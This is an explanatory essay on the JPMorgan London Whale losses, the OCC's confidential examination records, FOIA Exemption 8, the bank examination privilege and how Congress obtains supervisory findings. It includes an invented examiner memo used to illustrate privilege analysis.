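# Congress and Confidential Bank Examination Records: The London Whale Investigation and Its Lessons for AI Oversight

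## What were the London Whale trades, and who supervised the bank?

The London Whale trades were very large bets on corporate credit that a small team in the London office of JPMorgan Chase, the biggest bank in the United States, made in 2011 and early 2012. They cost the bank at least $6.2 billion. In March 2013, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a long report on the trades. Much of its evidence came from the bank's emails and recorded phone calls, and from the files of its federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The law ordinarily keeps a bank regulator's findings secret, so the case is a detailed example of how Congress can obtain confidential government findings about a private company, and of what happens when it publishes them. The same questions now apply to government bodies that test advanced AI models, because they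 also hold confidential findings.

### The trades

A credit derivative is a contract whose value depends on whether a company or group of companies will pay its debts. The basic type, the credit default swap, works like insurance. The buyer of "protection" pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. Prices change daily with traders' views of the company's credit risk, so a trader can lose a lot of money even if no company defaults.

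JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) made the London Whale trades. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E*, a Yale case study (Zeissler and Metrick 2019), the CIO managed a bond portfolio of about $350 billion, funded by deposits that the bank had not lent out. In 2006 its management agreed to trade credit derivatives as well. These were a hedge, meant to offset some of the bank's loan losses if many borrowers got into financial trouble at once. The positions became the Synthetic Credit Portfolio.

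The portfolio's net notional size grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of the year. By the end of March 2012 it had reached $157 billion, according to the hearing record, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). It had grown nearly fortyfold in fifteen months. Net notional size is the face value of the debt that the contracts refer to, after offsetting contracts that run in opposite directions. It gives some idea of how hard the position would be to get out of, but it is not the amount the bank stood to lose. An internal email of April 2012 put the CIO's net position in one index of investment-grade companies at $82.2 billion, or roughly 10 to 15 days of the whole market's trading.

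The trades grew out of the bank's plan to reduce the CIO's risk-weighted assets, the measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The simple way to do this was to sell protection that the portfolio already owned. Instead, on 26 January 2012, the trader Bruno Iksil (the "London Whale" of later headlines) proposed buying more protection on risky companies while selling even larger amounts on safer ones. In theory, the two sides would offset each other and the premiums from selling would help pay for the buying, but both sides made the portfolio bigger.

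The bank and the senators argued mainly over whether the portfolio was still a hedge by then. Ina Drew, the former head of the CIO, told the hearing that its core was a long-standing bet against risky companies, though she agreed that most of the positions dated from the first quarter of 2012. Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, objected that the bank's documents never identified the assets that the trades were supposed to hedge. Bank officials had already conceded much of the point. In April 2012 the CIO's finance chief, John Wilmot, confirmed to the OCC that the portfolio would now lose money if borrowers weakened, just as the bank's loans would. That June, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told another Senate committee that the portfolio had "morphed" into something that created new risks. It seems fair to call the portfolio a hedge in 2007, but not in March 2012.

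The traders also hid the extent of their losses. Until late January they had valued their contracts at the midpoint between the day's bids and offers, as is usual. Then they began using prices from the favorable end of that range. In March their own spreadsheet showed a difference of more than $400 million between the two methods, and the gap later passed $600 million. JPMorgan restated its first-quarter earnings that July but continued to argue that the traders' values were defensible under accounting rules.

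The bank's risk limits also failed to contain the trades. The portfolio's growth pushed the whole bank over its limit for value-at-risk, an estimate of how much it might lose on a bad day. Dimon approved a temporary increase, and within days the CIO had a new model that cut its own value-at-risk by nearly half. In early March, another model projected that the portfolio could lose some $6 billion in a year. Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, wrote to a colleague that the numbers looked like "garbage". Drew ordered the traders to stop on 23 March, but the positions stayed on the books and kept losing money. The bank's internal count put the first-quarter loss at $719 million. By the end of the year the total was $6.2 billion, about 3% of the bank's equity, which was painful but did not threaten its survival.

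### Who supervised JPMorgan

Several agencies shared the supervision of JPMorgan. The Federal Reserve oversaw the parent company, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw the investment bank and some other subsidiaries, and the OCC oversaw the national banks, which held the deposits. Because the CIO invested those deposits, the OCC was also its primary regulator, even for trades made in London. In practice, the agencies' work overlapped. In June 2012, the Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that the Federal Reserve was working with the OCC to help the bank take the risk out of the portfolio.

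The OCC is a bureau of the Treasury Department, founded in 1863. In 2011 it had about 3,700 employees and supervised some 2,000 institutions. It is funded mainly by fees from those institutions and receives no money from Congress. Zeissler and Metrick point out that the OCC in effect competes with state regulators for the banks it supervises, since a bank can choose a state charter instead of a national one.

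The OCC (2012) told a House committee in June 2012 that its work at the 19 largest banking companies was based on keeping examiners on site continuously, with an examiner-in-charge leading each team. Scott Waterhouse led the JPMorgan team of about 65 OCC staff, 60 of them at headquarters in New York and five in London. They carried out roughly 60 examinations a year, each covering a particular part of the business and lasting three to six weeks.

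Between examinations, OCC staff relied on what the bank sent them. For the CIO, the bank sent monthly reports on performance, profits and losses, and its own checks of traders' valuations, as well as notices whenever the office broke a risk limit. Some of the monthly reports stopped arriving in early 2012, and the OCC did not ask for them until newspapers reported on the trades.

### What examiners write down, and who may read it

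Resident examiners see far more of a bank than its shareholders do, and they write much of it down. Nearly all of this is *confidential supervisory information*, which is what a bank regulator learns, writes or concludes in examining a bank. The law keeps this information from the public. The documents that contain it are called supervisory records.

Many examination records are informal. Examiners take notes, email each other and write up meetings. According to one meeting summary from late January 2012, the CIO told the OCC that the book containing the derivatives was shrinking, when it was in fact growing fast. The files also include the bank's own reports.

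After an examination, the OCC sends the bank's senior management a *supervisory letter* describing what the examiners found and what the bank should or must improve. The letter may include *Matters Requiring Attention*, which are formal, nonpublic demands that the bank correct stated weaknesses. In the autumn of 2012, JPMorgan received six supervisory letters about the CIO, with a total of 20 Matters Requiring Attention. The letters' subjects included risk models, valuations and internal audit.

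The OCC also gives each bank a confidential *CAMELS rating*, named for the six things it covers: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The OCC lowered JPMorgan's rating in July 2012, citing "lax governance and oversight" in the CIO.

The public normally sees a regulator's formal enforcement orders, which legally compel a bank to act, but not its examination records. In January 2013, the OCC issued a cease-and-desist order directing JPMorgan's main bank to correct deficiencies in its derivatives trading. Investors could not learn that the bank's rating had dropped six months before the order, or how many corrections examiners had demanded, until the Senate report came out in March 2013.

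The OCC's review of its own performance, finished in October 2012, was also confidential. Thomas Curry had become Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the agency, just as the scandal broke. He described some of the changes that resulted from the review when he testified to the subcommittee.

### The subcommittee and the subpoena

The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations is part of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Levin, a Michigan Democrat, chaired it in 2013. John McCain, an Arizona Republican, had just replaced Tom Coburn as ranking minority member, the senior member from the party with fewer seats.

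The subcommittee's staff work across party lines more than is usual in Congress, and majority and minority staff both put their names to the Whale report. They cooperate partly out of goodwill and partly because of the *Rules of Procedure for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, printed in the Congressional Record. Under these rules, the chairman needs the approval of the ranking minority member or a majority of the members to call a public hearing in an investigation. The ranking member is also entitled to full information about an inquiry from its preliminary stage. The minority's chief counsel has access to all the material in the files, so when an agency gives the subcommittee a confidential document, both parties can see it.

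The senators agreed on the facts but not on the remedy. Levin wanted a stronger regulator to watch the banks closely. Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, thought the same history showed that regulators are "very incapable of preventing all these things".

Like most congressional committees, the subcommittee can issue subpoenas. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* explains that a subpoena is a legal order to appear and testify, to produce documents, or both. Someone with authority under the committee's rules must approve the subpoena, and someone must then serve it, which means delivering it to the person it names. Approval rules differ, but the Congressional Research Service (2018) found that most Senate committees let the chair and the ranking minority member authorize a subpoena together, and that many also have rules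 for their subcommittees.

Four former JPMorgan employees who were directly involved in the trading declined to cooperate, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not use its subpoena power to compel them because they lived abroad. The record therefore includes the traders' emails and recorded calls but not their answers to the senators' questions. Levin told the subcommittee that the bank and its regulators had cooperated, so it may not have needed a subpoena to get a particular document from them.

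### Timeline

- **6 April 2012.** Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* report that a JPMorgan trader in London has taken positions large enough to distort the credit market. The news surprises the OCC's examiner-in-charge at the bank.
- **13 April 2012.** JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, tells analysts that the trades are a hedge and that regulators know all about them. Dimon calls the affair "a complete tempest in a teapot".
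- **4 May 2012.** Braunstein and the bank's chief risk officer telephone Waterhouse to say that the portfolio has lost $1.6 billion since the start of April. The OCC insists on daily meetings.
- **10 May 2012.** JPMorgan announces a loss of $2 billion. Drew resigns the next day.
- **About June 2012.** The subcommittee begins its investigation, which by Levin's account has taken nine months when the hearing opens.
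- **14 January 2013.** The OCC issues its cease-and-desist order, with the bank's consent. The Federal Reserve issues a related order against the parent company.
- **14 March 2013.** The subcommittee releases its report, which runs to 307 pages and criticizes the OCC as well as the bank, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate report slams JPMorgan for risky trades* (2013).
- **15 March 2013.** The subcommittee holds its hearing. Drew, Weiland, Braunstein and other current and former JPMorgan executives testify first, followed by Curry, Waterhouse and a third OCC official.
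- **September and October 2013.** JPMorgan settles with four American regulators and one British one for a total of $1.02 billion, of which the OCC's share is $300 million.

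## Why are bank examination findings kept secret?

Regulators and courts give two main reasons for keeping examination findings secret. Banks speak more openly to examiners who keep confidences, and a published criticism could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. The practice is older than most of the law that now protects it. In 1939 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, called the privileged status of examiners' reports an "unbroken custom". It repeated the phrase in *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), its main decision on the subject.

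### Do the reasons hold up?

In the 1992 decision, the judges described supervision as a continuous back-and-forth in which examiners comment and the bank responds, and very little of it ends in a formal order. In 1991 the OCC issued 83 cease-and-desist orders while supervising about 3,800 national banks. The rest of its work depended on examiners telling managers frankly what worried them, and on managers answering just as frankly. The judges thought both sides would be less frank if outsiders could obtain the exchange later.

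Examiners have access even to highly sensitive information throughout an examination, as the Federal Reserve (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with two other regulators. But they still depend on a bank's willingness to share information, because their power only gets them the documents they know to ask for. It does not make a risk manager volunteer that a model looks wrong. Three trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), predicted in their *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ* that without secrecy, banks and examiners would sanitize their discussions and avoid creating written records. The groups speak for the banks, but the prediction is plausible.

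Confidentiality alone does not seem to be enough to make bankers open with examiners, though. JPMorgan misinformed the OCC about its derivatives book at a January 2012 meeting, when the confidentiality rules were in force. This one case does not show how bankers would behave without those rules.

Congress exempted bank examination reports from public records requests mainly to prevent bank runs. In *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited a 1978 ruling that identified the security of banks as the "primary reason" for the exemption, because disclosing frank criticism of a bank might cause "unwarranted runs". Protecting the relationship between banks and examiners was a secondary reason.

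The case for secrecy depends largely on whether a run would be unwarranted. A rumor can ruin a sound bank, because depositors who expect others to withdraw have good reason to withdraw first. But if the bank is failing, secrecy may only delay the withdrawals while the losses grow. The law also doesn't treat the danger of runs as overriding, since it requires regulators to publish their final enforcement orders, which usually concern more serious problems. The fear of runs is a good reason to withhold recent criticism of a fragile bank, but a much weaker reason to withhold an old report or one about a bank that can easily absorb its losses.

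Regulators and banks also worry that outsiders would misunderstand the reports. Examiners look for weaknesses, so even a healthy bank's report can read like a list of failures. The OCC (2026) has warned that banks would hesitate to share information if they expected the public to react badly to it. Trade associations made a similar argument about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which since 2022 had been able to publish its decisions to place nonbank companies under supervision. They supported the bureau's proposal to make these decisions confidential again, complaining that they rest on "inchoate risk assessments" and possibly inaccurate information, not on proven violations (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The risk of misunderstanding seems a poor reason never to publish findings, since they could be published with an explanation of how firm they are.

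### The Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 8 covers material "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that an agency uses to supervise financial institutions. The words "related to" make it very broad. It covers facts as well as opinions, and it can cover an entire report. (It does not allow an agency to refuse Congress.)

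Since 2016, however, an agency can withhold a record that falls within the exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. If it can release part of the record without such harm, it must do so.

A dispute over a report on HSBC, a British bank, has become the main test of this requirement. In 2012 HSBC accepted responsibility for serious failures in its controls against money laundering and agreed to let an independent monitor inspect its progress in fixing them. In January 2015 the monitor delivered a report of more than a thousand pages to the bank, the Justice Department and two financial regulators. The journalist Jason Leopold requested the report from the Justice Department in 2019. When the department did not release it, he and his employer, BuzzFeed, sued.

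The department won at first, but the D.C. Circuit overturned that result in *Jason Leopold v. DOJ* (2024) because the department had not explained how releasing each part would do harm. A judge in New York had already suggested redactions that he thought would deal with most of the danger, and the department had not answered him. The department had argued that a redacted report would lack context, but the appeals judges replied that Exemption 8 does not protect against missing context, so an agency cannot rely on the risk of misunderstanding alone.

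Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then read the redacted report in private and checked the department's claims against it. He explained in January 2026 that he was not persuaded that weaknesses from 2015 would still undermine confidence in HSBC a decade later, and he thought further redactions could keep useful information from criminals. He still allowed the department to withhold the whole report, because foreign regulators had shared information on the understanding that it would stay confidential, and disclosure might make them refuse to help future monitors.

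Leopold and BuzzFeed have appealed, and the court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the trade groups filed their brief in July 2026. For now, an agency can withhold an entire examination report, but it has to justify doing so part by part. The foreign regulators were decisive in the HSBC case, so an agency might find it harder to withhold every page of an old report on a purely domestic bank.

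### The rule that binds the bank

FOIA governs what an agency must release. A separate OCC regulation, 12 C.F.R. 4.37, prohibits a national bank and its directors, officers and employees from disclosing nonpublic OCC information without the agency's approval. There are narrow exceptions, such as sharing it with the bank's lawyers and auditors for business purposes. Another part of the regulation makes the information the OCC's property, even when the bank holds the documents.

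This secrecy can limit what a bank tells investors. Shareholders of Hudson City Bancorp sued M&T Bank over what it had left out of the documents for its takeover of their company. Bloomberg Law reported in *M&T Bank Escapes Hudson City Investors’ Lawsuit Over Acquisition* (2026) that M&T had won because the judge found that it could not lawfully have told them what its regulators thought.

The regulation also applies in ordinary employment disputes. A former TD Bank employee asked to see the redacted lines on seven of the 650 pages the bank had given her. In *Natallia P. Voinea v. TD Bank, N.A* (2026), the New Jersey Appellate Division let the bank keep those lines hidden. The court reasoned that OCC rules forbade the bank to disclose confidential reports of suspicious transactions, even if only the OCC could claim a privilege over them. The decision is unpublished and binds only the parties.

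Criminal laws back the regulation, but their reach is uncertain. The current rule refers to 18 U.S.C. 641, a statute against stealing or misusing government property, which suggests that a banker who leaks a supervisory letter could go to prison. The OCC now says that recent court decisions cast doubt on when prosecutors could use the statute this way, and it wants to remove the reference. The law is clearer about reports of suspicious transactions. The Bank Secrecy Act prohibits a bank from revealing that it has made such a report, and a willful violation can lead to a fine or imprisonment.

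### The bank examination privilege

When someone suing a bank subpoenas its regulator, a court decides whether the regulator must comply. To withhold its examiners' opinions and recommendations, the regulator needs the *bank examination privilege*, a qualified rule made by courts, because its own confidentiality rule does not settle the question. In *John W. Pyron v. Svenska Handelsbanken* (1993), the D.C. Circuit told a lower court not to rely exclusively on the Federal Reserve's regulations in deciding whether documents were privileged.

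The 1992 decision arose from a lawsuit by shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a company that owned several banks. They claimed the company had hidden the state of its property loans, and they subpoenaed examination records from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. The trial judge complained that "everybody has it at the bank, except the shareholders," and ordered the agencies to hand over everything they had already given to Fleet.

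The D.C. Circuit held that a regulator does not lose the bank examination privilege by sending its criticisms to the bank. The regulator has to share them so that the bank can fix the problems, and if sharing ended the privilege, there would be almost nothing left to protect. But the court ordered the agencies to produce the factual parts of their interview notes, because the privilege does not cover pure fact. It sent the rest back to the trial judge to weigh again.

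A year later, in another shareholder lawsuit, *Leonard I. Schreiber v. Soc'y for Sav. Bancorp, Inc* (1993), the same court explained the order in which a judge should address these questions. A Federal Reserve official had sworn that the facts in the records were too interwoven with opinion to separate, and the trial judge had accepted this without reading the documents. The appeals judges ruled that doing so let the agency decide the extent of its own privilege.

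Under *Schreiber*, the agency must first show that a document is not primarily factual. The judge then considers whether redaction can separate the facts from the opinions. If it can't, or if the document is wholly opinion, the judge decides whether the other side's need is strong enough to override the privilege. At this last stage the judge must weigh at least five factors:

- how relevant the evidence is;
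- whether other evidence is available;
- how serious the lawsuit and its issues are;
- what role the government plays in the lawsuit;
- whether disclosure would make government employees more timid in future.

The judge can read the documents privately and issue a protective order that limits who sees them and how they may use them. The D.C. Circuit thought a workable protective order would remove most of the danger to openness. It also noted that every court that had examined the nature of these reports had found them at least partly factual.

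Only the regulator can claim the privilege. The OCC relied on this rule in a 1997 letter explaining why it had told a bank's lawyers not to produce 12 years of examination reports, even for a judge's private inspection. The rule also means that a bank may have no protection if its regulator doesn't claim the privilege. WBK's *Litigation Developments* describes a lawsuit by military customers in which the OCC declined to intervene, and notes that the same court had earlier overruled another bank's attempt to withhold examination material on the same grounds.

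It is less clear whether the privilege covers what a bank gives its examiners. According to Dorsey's *The Basics of the Bank Examination Privilege* (2016), it can extend to a bank's responses to its regulator's opinions and recommendations. But in *Lundy v. Interfirst Corp* (1985), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the OCC claimed no privilege over documents that a bank had submitted in its regular examination. The distinction seems to be between answering a criticism and supplying ordinary records, though a letter could easily do both.

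### An invented examiner's memo

Suppose an OCC examiner at an imaginary bank, Harbor National, writes a six-sentence memo to her manager and does not send it to the bank. Shareholders later sue Harbor, claiming that its executives lied about the size of its derivatives book, and they subpoena the memo from the OCC.

1. *"The head of trading told me on 3 March that the book had shrunk since January."* This is a fact about a conversation, so the OCC must produce it, as the agencies had to produce the factual parts of their interview notes on Fleet. It may be the shareholders' best evidence. If the trader's own records show growth, he may have misled the examiner deliberately.

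2. *"According to the bank's February report, attached, the book grew by a third."* This is also factual. The attachment is an ordinary submission by the bank, the kind of document over which the OCC claimed no privilege in *Lundy*.

3. *"The desk lost $40 million in February, and I think its limits are far too loose."* The loss is a fact and the judgment about the limits is an opinion. The judge can order the OCC to release the first half and black out the second.

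4. *"I do not believe that the managers understand the risks they are taking."* This is the examiner's opinion, and the privilege covers it.

5. *"We should issue a Matter Requiring Attention and lower the bank's management rating."* The privilege covers this too, because it is a recommendation.

6. *"The three prices I found hardest to believe were for the Delta, Orion and Vega contracts."* The contracts' names are facts, but anyone who learned them from this sentence would also learn the examiner's opinion of the prices. Redaction can't separate the two.

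The judge would then weigh the five factors for the privileged material. The managers never saw the memo, so the examiner's low opinion of them is poor evidence of what they knew. The list of contracts is more useful, since the shareholders could use it to decide where to look, but they could probably find the suspect prices in the bank's own records. Fraud against investors is serious, which favors disclosure. Nobody is accusing the OCC of wrongdoing, and other examiners might write less frankly if they expected lawyers to read their memos. The judge would probably protect the opinions and the recommendation, but could rule either way on the sixth sentence, perhaps allowing disclosure under a protective order.

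The result might be different if the examiner had put her fourth sentence in a supervisory letter. The privilege would still apply, but the sentence would be more relevant because the managers would have read the warning before they spoke to investors.

A journalist who requested the memo under FOIA would have a harder time, because Exemption 8 would cover all six sentences, including the facts. The OCC would still have to explain what harm it expected from releasing each part.

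### Does the privilege work?

The privilege is supposed to assure banks and examiners in advance that their discussions will stay confidential. Epstein's *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended* argues that it often fails to provide that assurance because its protection depends on the type of lawsuit.

Federal courts hear some cases because they involve federal law, and others because the parties come from different states. The second kind is usually decided under state law. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, privileges created by federal judges apply only in the first kind of case, and state privilege law applies in the second. Courts have followed this rule even when the records belong to a federal regulator.

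Epstein gives two examples from 2015 in which the federal privilege failed to keep examination records secret. In a state-law case before a federal judge in Kentucky, the plaintiff wanted examination records from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The judge found that Kentucky did not treat such records as privileged, so they had no protection. In Texas, a party to a federal-law case wanted records from West Virginia's bank examiners. West Virginia law would have kept them secret, but the judge applied the weaker federal privilege and ordered disclosure.

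A statute could fix this. A statutory privilege already protects reports of suspicious transactions in both kinds of case. But in the 1970s Congress chose not to enact a rule that would have protected examination records, and a bill that regulators supported stalled in the late 1990s. Epstein suggests that judges could instead apply the federal privilege in state-law cases because effective bank regulation is a uniquely federal interest.

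The present arrangement has some merit. Congress declined to write specific privileges into the rules of evidence because it wanted judges to keep developing them case by case. Under the 1990s bill, judges in most cases would have done little more than confirm that a document was confidential. That would have been more predictable for banks, but deceived investors would have lost the chance to show that they needed the evidence. The examples are also less alarming than they look. The Kentucky case settled while the regulators were asking the judge to reconsider, and the court later vacated the ruling.

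The TD Bank decision suggests another reply. The former employee sued in state court under state law, but the New Jersey Appellate Division still kept the material confidential because federal law overrides state evidence rules. However, the judges relied heavily on statutes about suspicious transactions and grand juries, so an ordinary supervisory letter might not get the same protection. Epstein's complaint about unpredictability therefore still seems right, even if the remedy he favors would have a drawback.

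### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have recently concluded that parts of the system are too strict. On 25 June 2026 the FDIC's board approved a proposal to change its confidentiality rules (Orrick, *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval*, 2026). The proposal would let banks share confidential information with certain parties for business purposes, as long as both sides had signed a confidentiality agreement (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

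The OCC announced its own proposal on 3 August. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) calls the two proposals together a significant departure from existing practice. The OCC concedes that its current rules give too much weight to confidentiality and make it harder for the public to hold the agency accountable.

Under the OCC proposal, a bank could disclose confidential supervisory information without permission in six situations. For example, it could share the information with its affiliates or with American service providers that need it and have signed a confidentiality agreement. It could show its examination findings to a candidate for a senior executive post, but only to one candidate at a time and with the board's approval. It could also show them to a potential merger partner during good-faith negotiations.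 The OCC argues that a buyer who doesn't know about a bank's problems may turn out to be unable to fix them.

These changes would do little for the general public. Depositors would learn nothing from a confidential conversation between two banks, so there would be little risk of a run. The more significant change for outsiders is that the OCC would release records at least 25 years old in response to a FOIA request, unless an exemption applied and the agency also had good cause to withhold them. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will be out of date. Its 2012 records on JPMorgan would reach that age in 2037.

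The proposal would also clarify which of a bank's own documents are confidential. A business plan on the bank's computers would not be confidential supervisory information, but the copy it gave its examiners would be. A bank could therefore hand over emails and trading records without the OCC's permission if it had created them for its own business and they did not repeat what the regulator had told it. A supervisory letter would remain restricted, and only the OCC could waive the privilege over it.

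Comments on the FDIC proposal were due by 31 August, and on the OCC proposal by 5 October. Until the OCC adopts a final rule, its old rule remains in force, and a bank must still ask permission before showing its supervisory letters to a merger partner.

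## Can Congress obtain examination findings that are closed to the public?

A congressional committee can usually obtain examination findings that are closed to the public. The laws that keep these findings from the public either make an exception for Congress or give an agency no grounds to refuse it. But a committee gets most supervisory records by bargaining, because it has few ways to force a federal agency to hand over its files. It has better ways to force a bank to do so.

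### The power to investigate

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. The Supreme Court inferred the power to hold them from the power to make laws in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee investigating Harry Daugherty's conduct as Attorney General had summoned his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, and asked for some of the bank's records. When Mally did not appear, the Senate sent an officer to arrest him, and the Court upheld the Senate's power to make him testify. In *United States v. Navarro* (2026), the D.C. Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's reasoning that without information Congress would be "shooting in the dark". The court added that each house can delegate its full subpoena power to committees and subcommittees.

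*Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) arose after a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed a bank for the account records of an antiwar group that ran coffeehouses for soldiers. The group sued, claiming the senators only meant to harass it. The Supreme Court ruled for the senators under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which prevents anyone from questioning members of Congress "in any other place", such as a court, about their legislative work. Since then, judges have asked only whether the subject is within the committee's jurisdiction and whether the subpoena serves a legitimate task of Congress.

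The D.C. Circuit applied this test in *De la Torre v. Cassidy* (2026). Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of a bankrupt hospital chain, had ignored a Senate committee's subpoena and then sued the committee and 20 senators. The judges called his arguments "wholly meritless". They refused to consider the senators' motives and found it irrelevant that he might have refused to answer every question.

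An inquiry into bank supervision would easily pass the same test, since Congress created the OCC and writes the laws that its examiners enforce. A bank that objects to a subpoena therefore can't sue the senators to have it canceled. It has to either refuse to comply and defend itself if the Senate tries to enforce the subpoena, or find another party to sue.

Relevance is a more promising objection. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed a contempt conviction because a House committee had not made clear how its questions related to the subject of its investigation. The Court also said that Congress has no power to expose private affairs for the sake of exposure. A bank could more easily resist a demand for everything its examiners had written than a demand for their files on one failed trading book.

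### The dispute of 1912

Congress has had to fight for access to bank records. In 1912 a House subcommittee under Arsène Pujo, a Louisiana Democrat, began investigating whether a few financiers, chiefly J. P. Morgan, controlled the country's credit. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913), the subcommittee sent questions to about 30,000 banks and trust companies. About 12,000 answered at least in part, but most of the principal national banks in New York, Boston, Philadelphia and St. Louis refused.

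The national banks relied on a law that limited "visitorial powers", the powers to inspect and supervise a bank. Only the courts and those the banking act authorized could exercise them, and the act did not mention Congress. The subcommittee's lawyers thought the banks' reading was untenable because it put the banks beyond the control of Congress, which had created them. But a court case would have outlasted that Congress, so the subcommittee asked for a change in the law. The House passed the bill within two weeks, but the Senate Finance Committee voted against it, 7 to 6.

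The subcommittee also asked the Comptroller of the Currency for information, and he referred the request to President William Howard Taft. That December, Taft agreed to release what was already on file. He refused to have the Comptroller collect anything new because he thought that would make the Comptroller the investigator for a House committee. The House report said the files held only a fraction of what the subcommittee needed. It also noted that national bank examiners were freely sharing borrowers' names with the examiners of private clearing houses, while the Comptroller withheld the same names from Congress.

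Congress changed the law in December 1913, as part of the Federal Reserve Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on visitorial powers*, Congress, either house, or an authorized committee can now inspect a national bank or direct an inspection, so a national bank can no longer use the argument made in 1912. However, the provision covers inspections of banks and does not require the Comptroller to open his own files.

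### The exceptions for Congress

Later secrecy laws address Congress more directly. The Freedom of Information Act states, in 5 U.S.C. 552(d), that it does not authorize withholding information from Congress. The OCC can use Exemption 8 to withhold an entire examination report from a journalist, but not from a congressional committee.

The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricts what federal agencies can do with bank customers' records. It states that nothing in it authorizes a supervisory agency's staff to withhold information from "a duly authorized committee or subcommittee of the Congress". Congress used nearly the same words in a law that lets its own auditors examine the bank regulators.

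The criminal law has a similar exception. An examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers, or their collateral, without permission can go to prison for up to a year. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report*, the penalty does not apply if Congress, either house, or an authorized committee directs the disclosure.

These clauses remove grounds for refusing, but most do not require anyone to hand over records, so a committee needs a subpoena to compel disclosure. The 1978 clause also protects only the access of authorized committees, so it does not help a senator who writes to the OCC on his own.

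None of the clauses settles whether judge-made privileges, such as the bank examination privilege, bind a committee. Committees generally hold that these privileges apply only in lawsuits and that a chairman may choose whether to honor them. Courts have said little on the question. King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* notes that no federal appeals court has definitively decided it even for attorney-client privilege, and that committees and those claiming the privilege usually negotiate.

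In *Navarro*, the D.C. Circuit gave lawyers for companies some encouragement by repeating the Supreme Court's 2020 statement that recipients of congressional subpoenas "retain common law and constitutional privileges". Loeb, Manners-Weber and Mather (2026), in *DC Circuit Undercuts Congress's Subpoena Power*, argue that this gives the earlier statement fresh weight. It probably adds a little, but the judges did not have to decide the point because Peter Navarro was claiming executive privilege, which has a different basis.

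Even if the bank examination privilege applied, it would give the OCC only weak protection. The privilege is qualified, so a judge would weigh the agency's interest in keeping its examiners frank against the committee's need for the documents. A committee investigating the examiners' own mistakes would have a strong case that it needs them.

### Asking the agency

The easiest way to get supervisory records is to ask the regulator. A letter from a chairman has no legal force, so the Comptroller can refuse it for any reason, and the committee must then decide whether to issue a subpoena. Threatening to cut the agency's budget, the usual form of pressure, has little effect on the OCC because it gets no money from Congress. Still, the OCC has reason to comply, because its leaders have to testify before the same committees year after year and a refusal would look like an attempt to hide the agency's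 own failures.

A company may try to stop the agency from cooperating. Oil companies did this in the 1970s, when House members sought business secrets that the companies had given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a subcommittee wanted Ashland's estimates of its natural gas reserves. The law forbade the FTC to make trade secrets public, but the D.C. Circuit let it hand over the estimates because giving a document to a committee does not make it public, and Ashland had not shown that the subcommittee would publish the estimates.

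The same court held in *Exxon v. FTC* (1978) that judges should presume committees will handle such material responsibly. That presumption is generous, since a committee may well decide to publish what it receives. But a judge who stopped the agency from handing over the material would obstruct a congressional inquiry as much as one who blocked the committee directly.

Congress later required the FTC to notify a company immediately if a committee asks for information that the company has marked as confidential. The company can then argue for redactions, but it cannot block the disclosure. The congressional access clause in the Right to Financial Privacy Act does not require notice, so a bank may have to rely on its regulator to provide it as a courtesy.

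### A subpoena to the agency

If the Comptroller defied a subpoena, he would probably want to claim executive privilege, but he could not do so on his own authority. Navarro, a former aide to President Donald Trump, claimed it within three minutes of learning that a House committee planned to subpoena him, before he had read the subpoena or spoken to Trump. A jury convicted him of contempt of Congress. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction and held that only a president, or someone the president has authorized to do so, can invoke the privilege, a question the court had left open since 1977.

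The president would have trouble invoking executive privilege for bank examination records. The presidential communications privilege covers advice that the president and his immediate White House advisers have sought and received. It does not extend to agency documents that nobody submitted for the president's consideration, and an examiner's notes on a trading desk would almost never reach the White House.

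The executive branch claims broader protection for agencies' internal deliberations and investigative files. The Justice Department's *History of Refusals by Executive Branch Officials to Provide Information* includes a defense of withholding FBI files on the parole of four prisoners. The writer argued that disclosing the files would identify informants and that the FBI would be much less effective if any committee could obtain its reports. Regulators make a similar argument about bankers who confide in examiners.

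Courts have given this broader claim a mixed reception. In 2016 a federal judge accepted that the privilege for internal deliberations can apply against Congress. But she still ordered the Justice Department to produce records about a failed operation against gun traffickers, because the department had already made much of the information in them public.

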